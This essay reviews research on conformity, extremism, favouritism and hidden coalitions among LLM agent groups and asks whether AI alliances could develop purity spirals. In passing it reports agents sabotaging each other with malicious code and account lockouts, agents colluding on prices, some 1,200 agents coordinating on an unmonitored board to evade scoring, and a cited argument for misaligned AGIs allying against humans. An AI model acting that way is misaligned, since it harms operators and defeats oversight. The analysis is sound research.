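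A change in a group's position could also outlast its cause. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed position to a group of 50, then later removed them. On the gender question, the original 50 kept their new position. This resembles the fasting group, in which everyone went on fasting after the crisis had passed.

However, the invented example suggests that such a position may be fragile. It would take about 20 stubborn supporters of B to tip the group of 50 away from A, but only three stubborn supporters of A to tip it back. The estimate of three may be too hopeful, given how rarely a lone dissenter succeeded in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*.

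The experiment made conformity rather easy, because the agents had no memory, even of their own previous position, and the prompt gave them almost nothing to go on except the list. "Misalignment" is a strong word for a group agreeing on a preference such as pasta, or on the side of a political dispute that its model doesn't usually take. The agents also had only two fixed options, so a group could become unanimous but not stricter.

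Group size may matter less than it first seemed, and large groups may not be safer than small ones. Earlier work by De Marzo and others found that agents stop reaching a consensus once a group exceeds a critical size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which tested six models, attributes this to agents failing to notice a small majority in a long list of opinions. When three-quarters of the list agreed, the agents adopted the majority's position every time, however long the list was. Interaction also doesn't always push a group in the direction its members lean. De Marzo and colleagues cite research by Flint and others in which it could amplify, suppress or reverse the biases of individual models.

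### Adding a few extremists

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put up to ten extremists into a population of 104 agents. The extremists had instructions never to change their views and to give the most extreme answer on a seven-point scale. The ordinary agents had varied personalities and kept diaries of their beliefs. Each agent had about six neighbours in the network.

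In one scenario, modelled on the subprime mortgage crisis, the extremists urged everyone to withdraw their savings and spread rumours of collapse. With one extremist present, the average intention to withdraw money rose from 4.1 to 6.3. Across four such questions, ordinary agents moved about as far towards the extremist's answers with one extremist (2.79 points) as with five (2.80) or ten (2.76). All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

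Chen and colleagues measured the change from a survey taken before the agents interacted, but they didn't run the same discussion without extremists, so they can't tell how much of the panic the extremists caused. If ten extremists have no more effect than one, then one may be enough to panic a hundred agents, or none of them may have had much effect. Even after the first round, the results for one, five and ten extremists differed by at most 0.21 points. The scenario also described mortgage defaults, hidden losses and tightening credit, which could alarm agents on their own, and this news seems at least as likely a cause as the extremists.

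The size of the shift also depended on the model. In an election scenario with five extremists, populations running GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus moved by 2.8 to 2.9 points. Those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by 2.5 points in the first round, but by the fifth the shift had shrunk to 0.9.

Chen and colleagues used a better control when the agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They compared five rounds with five permanent defectors to five rounds without any. Among agents running GPT-5.5, cooperation fell from 95% to 83%. If the defectors had influenced nobody, it would have fallen only to about 91%. If the defectors' neighbours had stopped cooperating only with them, after the first betrayal, it would have fallen to about 87%. Some of the ordinary agents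 therefore probably became less cooperative with one another.

These experiments test whether extreme behaviour spreads, which would contribute to a purity spiral. But the extremists gained nothing by being extreme, and they started at the end of the scale, so nobody could outdo them.

### Discussion that ended in the middle

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents for group polarisation, the tendency of discussion to push people further the way they already lean. Four agents began with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to 3. They discussed the question until they agreed, and then each gave a new rating. If they behaved like people, their average rating should have risen above the initial 1.5.

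Across 24 discussions using three models, the average rating fell by only 0.09 points, and in 21 of them it ended between 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues then repeated the discussions with a sentence added to every agent's instructions. One version told the agents that they would rather speak their minds than settle somewhere in the middle. Speaking turns rose from 2.5 to 6.2 per discussion, but the final ratings were much the same. Three other sentences that should have increased polarisation also had no reliable effect. Only telling agents that they would rather not hold the group up had a clear effect, lowering the average by 0.23 points.

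The requirement to agree may have encouraged compromise, but the human experiment that inspired this one had the same requirement. A more serious limitation is that Liu and colleagues had only 23 usable comparisons for the sentence about speaking one's mind, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that agents become more extreme whenever they talk more. It also didn't reward extreme positions, because an agent that argued for a 3 won no more respect or allies than one that argued for a 1.

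### Favouring one's own group

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Yujiao Chen, 2026), the largest of these studies, examines why agents take sides. It used 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. A typical society had eight agents, split at random into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions that differed in only one respect.

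Earlier experiments had found that a group name alone is enough to produce strong favouritism, but the agents lost nothing by giving points away. Yujiao Chen found the same under those conditions, with most models giving their own group several more points than the other group, even with no history between them. When the agents could keep points for themselves, the median effect of the group name fell from about 6 points to about 2.

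The history the agents had seen mattered much more. Ten rounds of it added between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It even affected how the agents treated strangers, as long as the strangers had a group label.

To find out what the agents were learning from this history, Yujiao Chen replaced it with four kinds of invented record. In the first, each group had favoured itself. In the second, everyone had divided the points evenly. In the third, the agent's own group had favoured the other one. In the fourth, each group had favoured itself, but a member of the agent's own group had been mean to the agent and an outsider had been generous. The table shows by how many points agents then favoured a member of their own group. A negative number means they favoured the outsider.

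| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Mean member, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Most models did what they had seen their group do, even when this meant favouring the other side. When GPT-6 Astra played the first ten rounds itself, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, but after seeing a record of favouritism it favoured its own group too. It had split the points evenly only because it and its fellow agents had started that way, so the first result alone would have wrongly suggested that it was impartial. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards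 its own side.

This is good evidence that favouritism in these agents is mostly conformity to what they have observed. That is not entirely reassuring, because agents that copy a generous group would also copy a hostile one. But copying keeps a standard where it is, since an agent that sees its group give members 6 points and also gives 6 isn't outbidding anyone.

Yujiao Chen also tested whether a threat from outside makes agents more loyal. In some continuations of the game, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. Favouritism rose in some models, such as GPT-4o, and fell in others, such as GPT-5.1, with no general effect. So an outside threat doesn't reliably make agents favour their own group more, at least when they gain nothing by proving their loyalty.

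When a neutral third group was available, agents could give up three of their ten points to leave. None of the agents running GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra had said in a questionnaire that they would leave under attack from outside, but all of them gave up the points and left. This looks a little like preference falsification, although answering a questionnaire and choosing an exit are different tasks, and the agents may have had no settled preference to hide. On 14 of the 15 models, more than 90% of agents also gave up the points to leave when members of their own group had persecuted them. Departures like these could start evaporative cooling, but the experiment didn't track whether the agents that stayed became stricter.

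### Judging their own members

People sometimes judge a member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who did the same thing, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. A purity spiral would start more easily among agents that behaved this way, because they would already be looking for offenders in their own group.

Yujiao Chen tested this by having a group member cheat. Agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models then gave the cheater almost no points, but agents treated the rest of the group much as before. The test found no black sheep effect, in which groups judge their own wrongdoers more harshly than outsiders who do the same. Several models were more lenient with a cheater from their own group than with one from the other, by between 1 and 4.3 points.

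The agents could also give up a point to publicly disavow the cheater. For 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, at least 96% of agents did so, as did all the agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. Only 12% of agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, and none running Claude Opus 5.5. This public disavowal is the closest any of these experiments comes to the second-order signalling of the fasting group.

But when the rest of the group condemned the cheater, the rate at which agents running GPT-4.1 disavowed him fell from 100% to 67%. This doesn't fit the runaway game, in which denunciation by others gives a member a reason to join in. When the group excused him, disavowal fell further, to 44% on GPT-4.1 and 8% on another OpenAI model, o3. The agents seem to have followed the group's judgement, or to have left the condemning to others if it had already been done.

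But the agents had no reason to compete, because no other agent chose allies for disavowing the cheater and nobody attacked those who kept quiet. The result shows what agents do when they gain nothing by denouncing a cheater. They might behave quite differently if it won them followers.

After two members had persecuted an agent, a public reprimand from the rest of the group restored the agent's attachment to the group better than an apology or the return of the stolen points did, on 14 of the 15 models. A group of agents could therefore use public criticism to keep its members together. This criticism could turn into a contest if the critics gained by being harsher than one another.

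### Tribes that the software created

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes agents that compete for a scarce resource and split into tribes. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with limited room, such as a set of charging points for cars. If there was room for everyone who tried, they each won a point and those who held back lost one. If too many tried, the scores reversed.

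The agents ran on very small, old language models with at most 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model predicted how many agents would try next. A separate setting, which changed with experience, determined how often an agent acted on this prediction rather than doing the opposite. The agents usually formed two tribes of three, one that mostly followed the predictions and one that mostly did the opposite, with one agent left over.

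Tribes reduced overcrowding when there was very little room. With two places, the system was overloaded about 12 percentage points less often than when agents learned without forming tribes. Two opposing blocs of three don't all go in at once, as seven agents acting together would. When there was plenty of room, tribes generally made things worse.

When there was only one place, agents in the tribe of followers won in 84% of rounds, although the system was overloaded in 92% of rounds. Johnson compares this to tribal dominance in the novel. But an agent that held back won a point whenever the system was overloaded, so much of the tribe's success probably came from holding back.

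Johnson wrote a program that grouped agents with similar settings into tribes, tracked their loyalty and moved an agent to another tribe when its loyalty fell too low. The language models only predicted numbers and did not form the tribes themselves. Johnson says it is still an open question whether agents would form such groups through interaction alone. The experiment tests what factions do once they exist, and these factions had no norm that members could compete to uphold.

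### Coalitions hidden inside the models

If agents did form alliances, an observer might not be able to tell from their behaviour. Two agents may act alike because they are cooperating, or because they had similar training. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) try to distinguish these cases in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* by measuring how much one agent's internal activity reveals about another's. They then draw a network of these links and divide it where the links are weakest.

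Researchers trained 12 small neural networks in three groups of four and rewarded each network for choosing the same action as its group. The method separated the groups correctly in four of five runs. When two networks swapped groups halfway through, it tracked the change in all five runs, although the networks' rewards soon returned to their old level.

Berg and colleagues also trained 12 agents separately to give the same answers as others in their supposed group. The agents agreed 98% of the time, and standard methods based only on behaviour found three coalitions, while the new method correctly found none.

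This comparison has a problem. In the main experiment, members of a group didn't send one another messages but received the same target as part of their input, so their internal activity could be linked simply because they shared that target. In the test with separately trained agents, Berg and colleagues removed this link by giving every agent a different input. When they gave those agents the same inputs, the false coalitions reappeared. The method may be detecting which agents receive the same information, which is useful to know but doesn't show that they are working together.

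Berg and colleagues also applied the method to a single small language model as it read about four people. The method recovered the teams described in the text in all five runs. When the text put Alice on a team with Bob but described her as working closely with Carol, the model's internal activity followed the team labels. This shows that a model can represent other people's alliances, but not that a group of agents can form one, let alone demand more and more of its members.

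### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, created a more direct conflict by putting three Claude agents in the same software project with incompatible instructions, according to *When AI Agents Clash*. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes three groups of agents instead of three agents, and reports that each group had to convert a Python program into a different language.

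In a passage posted on skybrian-links.exe.xyz, Anthropic apparently calls the result "a multiagent turf war". Agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

Some agents stopped fighting and began to coordinate after they worked out that the others were following different instructions and weren't hostile. This suggests that the fighting came at least partly from a misunderstanding.

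The researchers built the conflict into the task and gave the agents extensive control over the machine, so the experiment shows how such a conflict can escalate but not how often one would arise in ordinary use. The agents also had no shared norm, because each was trying to finish its own job. Their attacks became more severe even though no agent was trying to look more devoted than the others. Walder likewise explains the Red Guards without a contest over purity.

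In at least one real incident involving many agents, some used attack methods that others had shared on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any of the agents tried to report or stop the others.

### Are the agents just repeating human stories?

Language models are trained on human writing, including accounts of Asch's experiments, novels about tribes and political quarrels. An agent that turns on its neighbours may be responding to its situation or repeating a story from its training data. Yujiao Chen cites a paper in which Barrie and Törnberg argue that researchers can't tell the two apart. Chen also cites a review that found that 90% of studies of language-model societies broke at least one principle of validity.

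Repeating training text doesn't explain everything these agents do. Group polarisation and the black sheep effect are well known in psychology, so a model that only repeated its training text should have shown both. Liu and colleagues didn't find group polarisation, and Yujiao Chen didn't find the black sheep effect. But models are also given further training to be polite and helpful, which could explain why they compromise or forgive.

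The effect of a group label looks more like acting. When Yujiao Chen stopped telling one model's agents that they would receive nothing either way, the share that gave all ten points to one side fell from more than half to a quarter. It fell to zero when the agents could keep points. They apparently acted like loyal group members mainly when they gave up nothing by doing so.

The points in these experiments bought the agents nothing, and losing them was only described in a prompt. An agent may therefore keep points because people in its training text tend to keep money, rather than because it responds to incentives when something is at stake. The learning agents studied by Johnson and by Berg and colleagues did adapt to rewards, but they had no moral language in which to denounce anyone.

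The damage is just as real whether an agent attacks a rival because it is imitating a story or because it is responding to incentives, but knowing the reason helps predict when it will attack. Imitation should be strongest where the situation resembles something in human writing, and might disappear if a researcher replaced a familiar moral cause with an invented one. A response to incentives should survive that change but weaken when the reward is removed.

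The wording of a prompt can also create or remove a result. With GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting the task in plainer prose reduced the effect of ten rounds of history from 3.8 points to about zero. The effect persisted under every wording on the nine stronger models, so wording alone doesn't explain it. Liu and colleagues found a more extreme example when they tested 26 sentences telling each agent that it disliked being worse off than others. Half of the sentences moved cooperation in the opposite direction from what they had predicted.

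Their method is a reasonable way to test whether a norm has really emerged. They write down the expected result in advance, then run each group with and without one added instruction, using several models and many wordings. They also check the order of events. In one experiment, 16 agents contributed credits to shared projects and changed partners between rounds. Telling them that they tended to copy the people around them raised contributions by 1.8 credits on average. Most of this increase appeared in the first round, before the agents had seen what anyone else did, so it came from the instruction making them more generous at the start, not from cooperation spreading between them.

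In a separate game where agents could punish one another, 52% of the punishment fell on those who had contributed at least the average amount. This resembles the results from the cities where students punished cooperative members of their group, but the resemblance may be misleading. Agents chose to contribute in 85% of their decisions, so a large share of them could have been at or above average anyway, and random punishment might have produced a similar figure. When agents were told to punish more readily, the number of punishments more than tripled, but they then contributed slightly less often.

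### Whether any of them outbid one another

Suppose an agent joins a group whose members each give up three points for a shared cause. A conforming agent also gives three. A biased agent favours members of its own group, and an agent in conflict attacks others that obstruct it. An agent engaged in moral outbidding gives four to look better than those who gave three, and the others then have to give more to keep their standing.

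None of the experiments described here measured whether agents compete to push their group's norms to extremes. De Marzo and colleagues gave agents only two options, which left no room for gradual escalation. Chen and colleagues used a seven-point scale, but the extremists already held the end position and no agent gained by moving towards them. In Liu's discussions, an agent could take a stronger position than the others but gained nothing from it. Yujiao Chen's agents did pay to disavow a cheater, but the price was fixed and the other agents did not reward them for it.

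A fairly small change to Yujiao Chen's societies could test whether agents outbid one another. Each agent could publicly donate between zero and ten points to an invented cause, and the others could then choose whom to work with. The program would assign partners at random in one comparison run and hide the donations in another. If agents outbid one another, donations should climb when partners can see them and choose, and an agent that still gives three should start losing partners it would have kept earlier. If donations settle at three in every version, the agents are conforming. If donations climb just as quickly when they are hidden, something in the instructions is probably causing the rise.

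## Could competing AI alliances develop purity spirals?

Nobody seems to have argued in print that AI alliances, meaning groups of AI agents that cooperate internally and compete with other groups, could develop purity spirals. Some writers worry that AI tools could make human spirals worse, and others discuss which values AI systems would keep if they had to compete. Neither describes agents that try to look more devoted than their allies, so that part of the argument is an inference from the models of human groups.

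### AI tools in human hands

A comment on Wei Dai's LessWrong thread *What determines the balance between intelligence signaling and virtue signaling?* imagines another Cultural Revolution, made worse by AI. During the original, almost everyone who kept a diary, including the commenter's parents, either burned it or had it used as evidence against them. Many people today couldn't destroy their digital records. The original ended after people became exhausted and Mao died, but the commenter fears that AI assistance could keep the next one going.

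This could happen if accusations became easier to make. In the runaway game's fasting example with a harm of 0.4, the fast stopped at 56% of the group because the least committed member's total burden of 2.3 points was slightly above the limit of 2.26. If a program that searches old posts and drafts accusations reduced the burden of outrage from 0.3 to 0.2, the total would fall to 2.2 and everyone would end up fasting. A small saving in effort could therefore tip a group already close to the limit, although accusations that anyone can produce in seconds may stop impressing people.

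One reply to the comment was that Barack Obama couldn't have started such a movement in the United States even if he had tried, so conditions in China must have been different. The Chinese and Soviet cases support this reply, because both depended on a ruler who rewarded zeal, and a search tool doesn't provide such a ruler.

Dai has also written that morality is largely a status game, and that people avoid saying so because talking about status lowers their own. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, he discussed how such games distort decisions about the future of AI. These arguments are about competition between people, which AI tools could make worse even if AI agents never tried to outdo each other.

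### A scenario with purchasing agents

Suppose 100 purchasing agents, each working for a different company, form an alliance and agree to deal only with systems that keep their commitments. Two of them break contracts, and the rest cut them off. At this point the rule is sensible and every remaining agent follows it, so following it wins an agent no extra business.

One agent then announces that it won't deal with anyone who still trades with the two violators. Cautious companies prefer that agent, so other agents adopt the same policy to keep their customers. Once they all have the policy, another agent stands out by refusing to deal with anyone who hasn't cut off the violators' trading partners.

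Suppose each agent has six regular partners, and half of the agents who should cut a tie keep trading because they have orders to complete. The two violators have 12 partners, six of whom keep trading and become offenders. Those six have 30 other partners, 15 of whom keep trading and become offenders too. After three rules, 23 agents are outcasts, although only two broke a contract. A fourth rule would add about 37 more, ignoring overlaps.

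If only one agent in ten kept trading, the same rules would produce about four outcasts in total, however many rules the alliance added. The threshold for runaway growth is one in five, because each new offender has five other partners to pass the offence on to. Harsh penalties might therefore limit the number of outcasts by frightening agents into cutting ties quickly. Each new rule would still give the remaining agents more to check. An agent checks its six partners under the first rule, another 30 agents under the second, and nearly the whole alliance under the third.

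This escalation isn't necessarily a purity spiral. If trading with a violator exposes an agent to malware or bad debts, the second rule is ordinary caution, like the hospital's stricter hand-washing. It becomes outbidding if the danger hasn't changed and agents win partners by being stricter than their competitors. An alliance that used Stern Judging from the start would already condemn anyone who helped an offender, so it would have all these rules and couldn't escalate in this particular way.

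### What the scenario depends on

Agents would need to display loyalty only if it were hard to observe. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a relevant test, in which an agent had to make decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle work out who was lying. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to 62% for agents running Anthropic's Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. Newer models do better on this test, but even with a complete log of an agent's past behaviour, its allies can't know how it will act when it has much more to gain from betraying them than it ever has.

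The agents must also gain when others choose them as partners. At present, people usually decide which agents work together. Anthropic notes that agents have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. They therefore have little reason to outbid each other today. The lack of a reputation also makes agents harder to trust. The obvious remedy is a public record of each agent's behavior, which would give them a reputation to compete over.

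Whether agents compete depends on how the alliance uses such a record. Every agent can meet a requirement to keep 99 of its last 100 commitments, but only ten can appear on a list of the ten most trustworthy. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) tested language models in a contest where they were judged against one another, and warned them that losers would get nothing and leave the platform. The models used more puffery and more incendiary language than models in an ordinary debate. So a relative standard and a penalty for falling behind can change how agents talk. However, these models were trying to win an argument and had no shared norm to outdo one another in following.

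Leaving has to be difficult too. An AI agent could switch alliances in seconds if its owner wanted. In Yujiao Chen's experiment, most agents gave up three of their ten points to escape a group that persecuted them. An agent in a real alliance might lose more by leaving, such as its trading record and access to shared tools, and a rival alliance might not trust a defector. If leaving is easy, the alliance can still become stricter through evaporative cooling, but it will harm fewer agents.

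The last condition is a rival worth uniting against. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, report tribalism among agents that share a limited resource. Other agents seem too willing to cooperate with their rivals. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, those with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those without one still matched each other's prices to the penny. Two alliances that divide up a market this way have less need for loyal members.

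Rival alliances could also distract agents from competing over purity. A participant in Dai's thread argues that an outside threat gives people something to measure themselves against, and that without one they compete by showing loyalty and virtue. An alliance could instead rank its members by the contracts they win from a rival, which are easy to count. According to another comment in the thread, people look for signs of virtue when they fear betrayal from within. If both comments are right, a rival should restrain a purity spiral by competing openly but worsen it by sending in infiltrators.

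### If agents can inspect one another

People can't read one another's minds, but AI agents may be able to do something similar. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a LessWrong essay, lists code inspection among the usual arguments that advanced AI systems could trust one another. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports a hopeful version from the researcher known as davidad, who expects formal tools to let well-behaved AIs prove things to one another and form a defensive coalition. Agents that could prove their loyalty would not need to demonstrate it through sacrifice, as people do when they fast.

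The runaway game can show how much difference this makes. Lie-Panis and Dessalles didn't apply it to AI agents, so what follows is a new use of their formula with invented numbers. In their game, universal signalling is stable if

*c*₂ < (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*h*/(1 − *p*₂),

where, as before, *c*₂ is the cost of outrage, *h* is the harm of an accusation, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of noticing a quiet member's display and an outraged one's.

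Suppose observers notice 50% of quiet agents' displays and 80% of outraged agents' displays. An accusation takes 0.6 points from its target, and expressing outrage takes 0.5 points from the agent that does it. The limit on *c*₂ is then 0.9, so universal signalling is stable. If inspection lets observers notice 75% of quiet agents' displays, the limit falls to 0.15, so an agent does better by keeping quiet and universal signalling is no longer stable.

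That is a large effect, but it assumes that inspection makes only the quiet agents more visible. Suppose inspection instead reveals half of the displays that observers would otherwise have missed, whoever made them. Observers then notice 75% of quiet agents and 90% of outraged ones. Quiet agents are still two and a half times as likely to go unnoticed, and therefore to be picked by accusers, so the limit stays at 0.9. Any inspection that works equally well on everyone shrinks *p*₂ − *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂ in the same proportion, so the limit doesn't change.

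This holds only while accusers can always find someone whose display they missed. Suppose inspection revealed 99.5% of the missed displays in an alliance of 50 agents. Each observer would then have only a 1 in 400 chance of still missing a quiet agent's display. The quiet agent could expect at most about 0.12 accusations and would lose about 0.07 points, far less than the 0.5 it saves by keeping quiet. Nearly perfect inspection should therefore end the pressure to denounce others, but fairly good inspection might not reduce it at all.

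Nearly perfect inspection seems a long way off. An agent could show its allies one program and run another. Competing companies are unlikely to share their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Watching what agents do is a poor substitute because, as Berg and colleagues point out, behaviour alone often doesn't reveal a coalition.

An agent might be able to prove that it will pay every invoice within 30 days, but it can't prove that it is loyal unless the alliance first agrees on exactly what loyalty means. Without that agreement, loyalty can always be interpreted more strictly.

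Agents could even compete to show how open they are to inspection. An agent that opens its logs looks more trustworthy than one that doesn't. Once every agent has opened its logs, one of them can stand out by also publishing its instructions, and then its customers' messages. The contest ends when an agent has nothing left to reveal, but by then it has also exposed all of its owner's secrets.

### If the agents are copies

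Copies of the same model may have little to prove to one another, because a display of purity that every copy makes can't distinguish any of them. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes an argument that good reasoners come to reason alike and can predict one another, while flawed thinkers are flawed in different ways. Copies already behave much alike. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name for their version of the code.

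However, identical weights don't guarantee trust. The agents that sabotaged one another's work in Anthropic's software project were copies of one model. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Copies of newer models seem much better at working out that a conflict comes from their instructions, though some locked the others out before making peace.

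Copies could also escalate together. Suppose ten copies have each given 3 points to a common cause, and each decides to stand out by giving one more than the last round's average. They all give 4, then 5, and after seven rounds they all give 10, although none of them was ever ahead. A copy that realised the others were reasoning the same way would see that it couldn't stand out like this. Anthropic's agents don't always make that inference. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered their own rewards.

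A spiral still seems unlikely among copies that belong to one company, because the company can tell them what standard to meet. It is more plausible in alliances that mix models from several companies and have no common owner.

### If they don't care about status

The runaway game doesn't require a desire for status, which evolution may have given people but AI agents may lack. The players only have to benefit from having followers and lose something when others accuse them. For example, a purchasing agent has a reason to want more partners because it gets better prices when it has them.

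Selection could produce the same behaviour without any motive. Suppose 1% of agents display their loyalty conspicuously, and companies copy these agents 10% more often than the rest because the displays attract more partners. The loyal-seeming agents would make up half the population after about 48 rounds of copying. Training could have a similar effect if the people or programs that grade agents' work give higher marks for sounding committed to the team.

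Selection will also eliminate displays that take up so much of an agent's working time that its owner earns less, because companies will copy that agent less often. Owners who pay for every hour of computing have good reason to notice the lost time. This seems the best reason to doubt that AI agents would carry a useless display very far, but it gives no protection against displays that harm other people instead, as when Chinese officials exaggerated the harvest.

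*Norms at a Price* (2026) predicts almost the opposite of a purity spiral. It argues that agents trained with rewards follow a norm only when someone is likely to catch them breaking it, so norms should erode where agents interact most and people observe least. Its example is the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents coordinated on an unmonitored message board they had improvised, partly to evade the program they expected to score them.

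Both predictions could come true in the same alliance. A purity spiral makes agents act more strictly in front of one another, so a member might denounce violators in public and cheat when nobody is looking. Some of the agents in the July incident also risked their own tasks for the group. That looks like loyalty, but it would be outbidding only if they gained by risking more than the others did.

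### Whether competition would keep values moderate

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that fierce competition among many AI systems needn't destroy everything people value, because human values themselves came out of such competition. Cooperating groups beat individuals who fought alone, so evolution favoured affection and the anger that makes people punish cheats. Societies then built ideals such as duty, honour and piety on these drives. Millidge thinks AI systems might develop something similar if many of them have roughly equal power, benefit from trade, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved.

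This is more reassuring about cooperation than about purity spirals. Spirals can grow out of piety and the punishment of cheats, and agents that meet repeatedly and remember one another can build a reputation for strictness. Millidge suggests that AI systems could remember an offence that a person would have forgotten after 60 years. This would discourage cheating, but it would also let an ambitious agent denounce others for offences committed decades ago.

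Another part of the talk does count against spirals. Millidge points out that no single species takes over the ocean, because the more common a species becomes, the more others gain by evolving ways to counter it. Similarly, strict alliances could create an opening for lax ones. The 23 outcasts in the scenario could trade with one another, or with a second, less strict alliance, which would gain customers each time the strict one added a rule. This should work as long as the outcasts can find one another. It would protect them better than it would protect the strict alliance, which might go on shrinking.

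In *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant argues that a sufficiently strategic AI wouldn't need built-in drives such as curiosity, play or anger, because it could work out when to act as if it had them. On this view, competition between clever strategists doesn't produce real friendship, which means valuing a friend for her own sake.

If that is right, an AI agent that acts friendly only when it benefits would also act devout only when it benefits. It would join a purity contest more readily than a sincere moderate would, but drop out sooner than a sincere zealot because it would have no reason to continue once the rewards stopped.

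The number of rivals may also matter. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarizes an argument, made in one talk, that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. In reply, Liam Patell used evolutionary game theory to show that states can preserve their citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two compete. Neither talk was about AI alliances, but an experiment on them could easily vary the number of groups.

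### Telling outbidding from imitation

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes an exchange that looks a lot like the start of a purity spiral. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an agent called WinWard posted a call for AI autonomy titled "Wake the Machine". Other agents praised it, and some went further with calls such as "join our cause". None of them gave a balanced view or refused to take part.

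The paper calls this a sycophancy loop, in which agents agree with whatever came before because agreement is easy. Outbidding would also explain the escalation if agents that went further attracted more attention. One exchange, especially one the researchers selected as an illustration, isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The agents' owners may also have influenced the posts.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by controlling what an agent sees. It would adapt the test in which agents donate publicly to an invented cause and choose their partners. Before donating, each agent would read an invented record of ten earlier members, listing how much each gave and how many partners each attracted. The table shows the donation to expect if the agent follows the majority, copies the most successful member, or tries to outdo that member.

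| Record | Follows the majority | Copies the most successful | Tries to outdo the most successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine gave 3 and one gave 5, who had the most partners | 3 | 5 | 6 or more |
| Nine gave 5 and one gave 2, who had the most partners | 5 | 2 | Less than 2 |
| Nine gave 3 and one gave 5, and a lottery assigned the partners | 3 | No clear prediction | 0 |

The first row tests the most important distinction, between copying and outbidding. An agent that gives 5 has learned what works, and a group of such agents would settle at 5. Only agents that give 6 would keep the standard rising. The second row tests whether agents simply favor large numbers. The lottery tests whether they still donate when donating can't win them partners.

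Whole groups could then play for 30 rounds, with 100 points each per round so that they don't quickly reach a ceiling. The researcher would add one scripted agent that always gives 3. If that agent has eight partners in round 5 and two in round 25, giving 3 has stopped being safe. This is the most direct sign of a spiral, and researchers can observe it without guessing the agents' motives.

Further versions could test the other conditions:

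- In some runs, two alliances compete for a prize. In half of these the donations help an alliance win, and in the other half they are pure waste. Rivalry should restrain only the wasteful kind.
- Agents can pay a point to denounce someone who gave less. The runaway game predicts that more of them will end up making large donations when accusations do more harm.
- Agents can inspect one another, with the program revealing none, half or 99.5% of the donations they would have missed. If the formula is right, revealing half should make little difference.

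The researcher should also measure beforehand how strongly each model follows a majority, using De Marzo and colleagues' method. She could then predict how far conformity alone would move a group and compare that prediction with the result.

Group size needs testing as well. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that the effects of interaction on a model's biases change unevenly as groups grow. Good behavior in a group of ten agents is therefore weak evidence of how a group of 100 would behave. Testing six versions with three models and three group sizes, using 20 groups for each combination, would take 1,080 groups, about a quarter of the number that Yujiao Chen ran.

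A clear result would show that agents can outbid one another, but not how often they would outside a laboratory. The agents might also be imitating stories in their training data, so the experiment should compare a familiar moral cause with an invented one.

### Designs that might prevent a spiral

To guard against a purity spiral, an alliance could set a fixed threshold, such as keeping 99 of the last 100 commitments, and give no credit for exceeding it, so agents would gain nothing by being stricter on that point. As with a tithe, they could still compete over something the threshold left out, so the alliance would also have to stop publishing rankings of who is most loyal.

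It could also hold agents responsible only for their own broken commitments, and let old offences expire. In the scenario, this would keep the number of outcasts at two. But a violator could keep doing business through accomplices. An exception for agents that knowingly help someone cheat would deal with most of this, if someone other than the competing agents decides what counts as knowing.

A referee like this seems useful in general. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, adding a fair judge reduced the models' competitive behaviour but didn't eliminate it. A referee could also penalise unfair accusations. In the fasting game, a high enough penalty would make the universal fast unstable.

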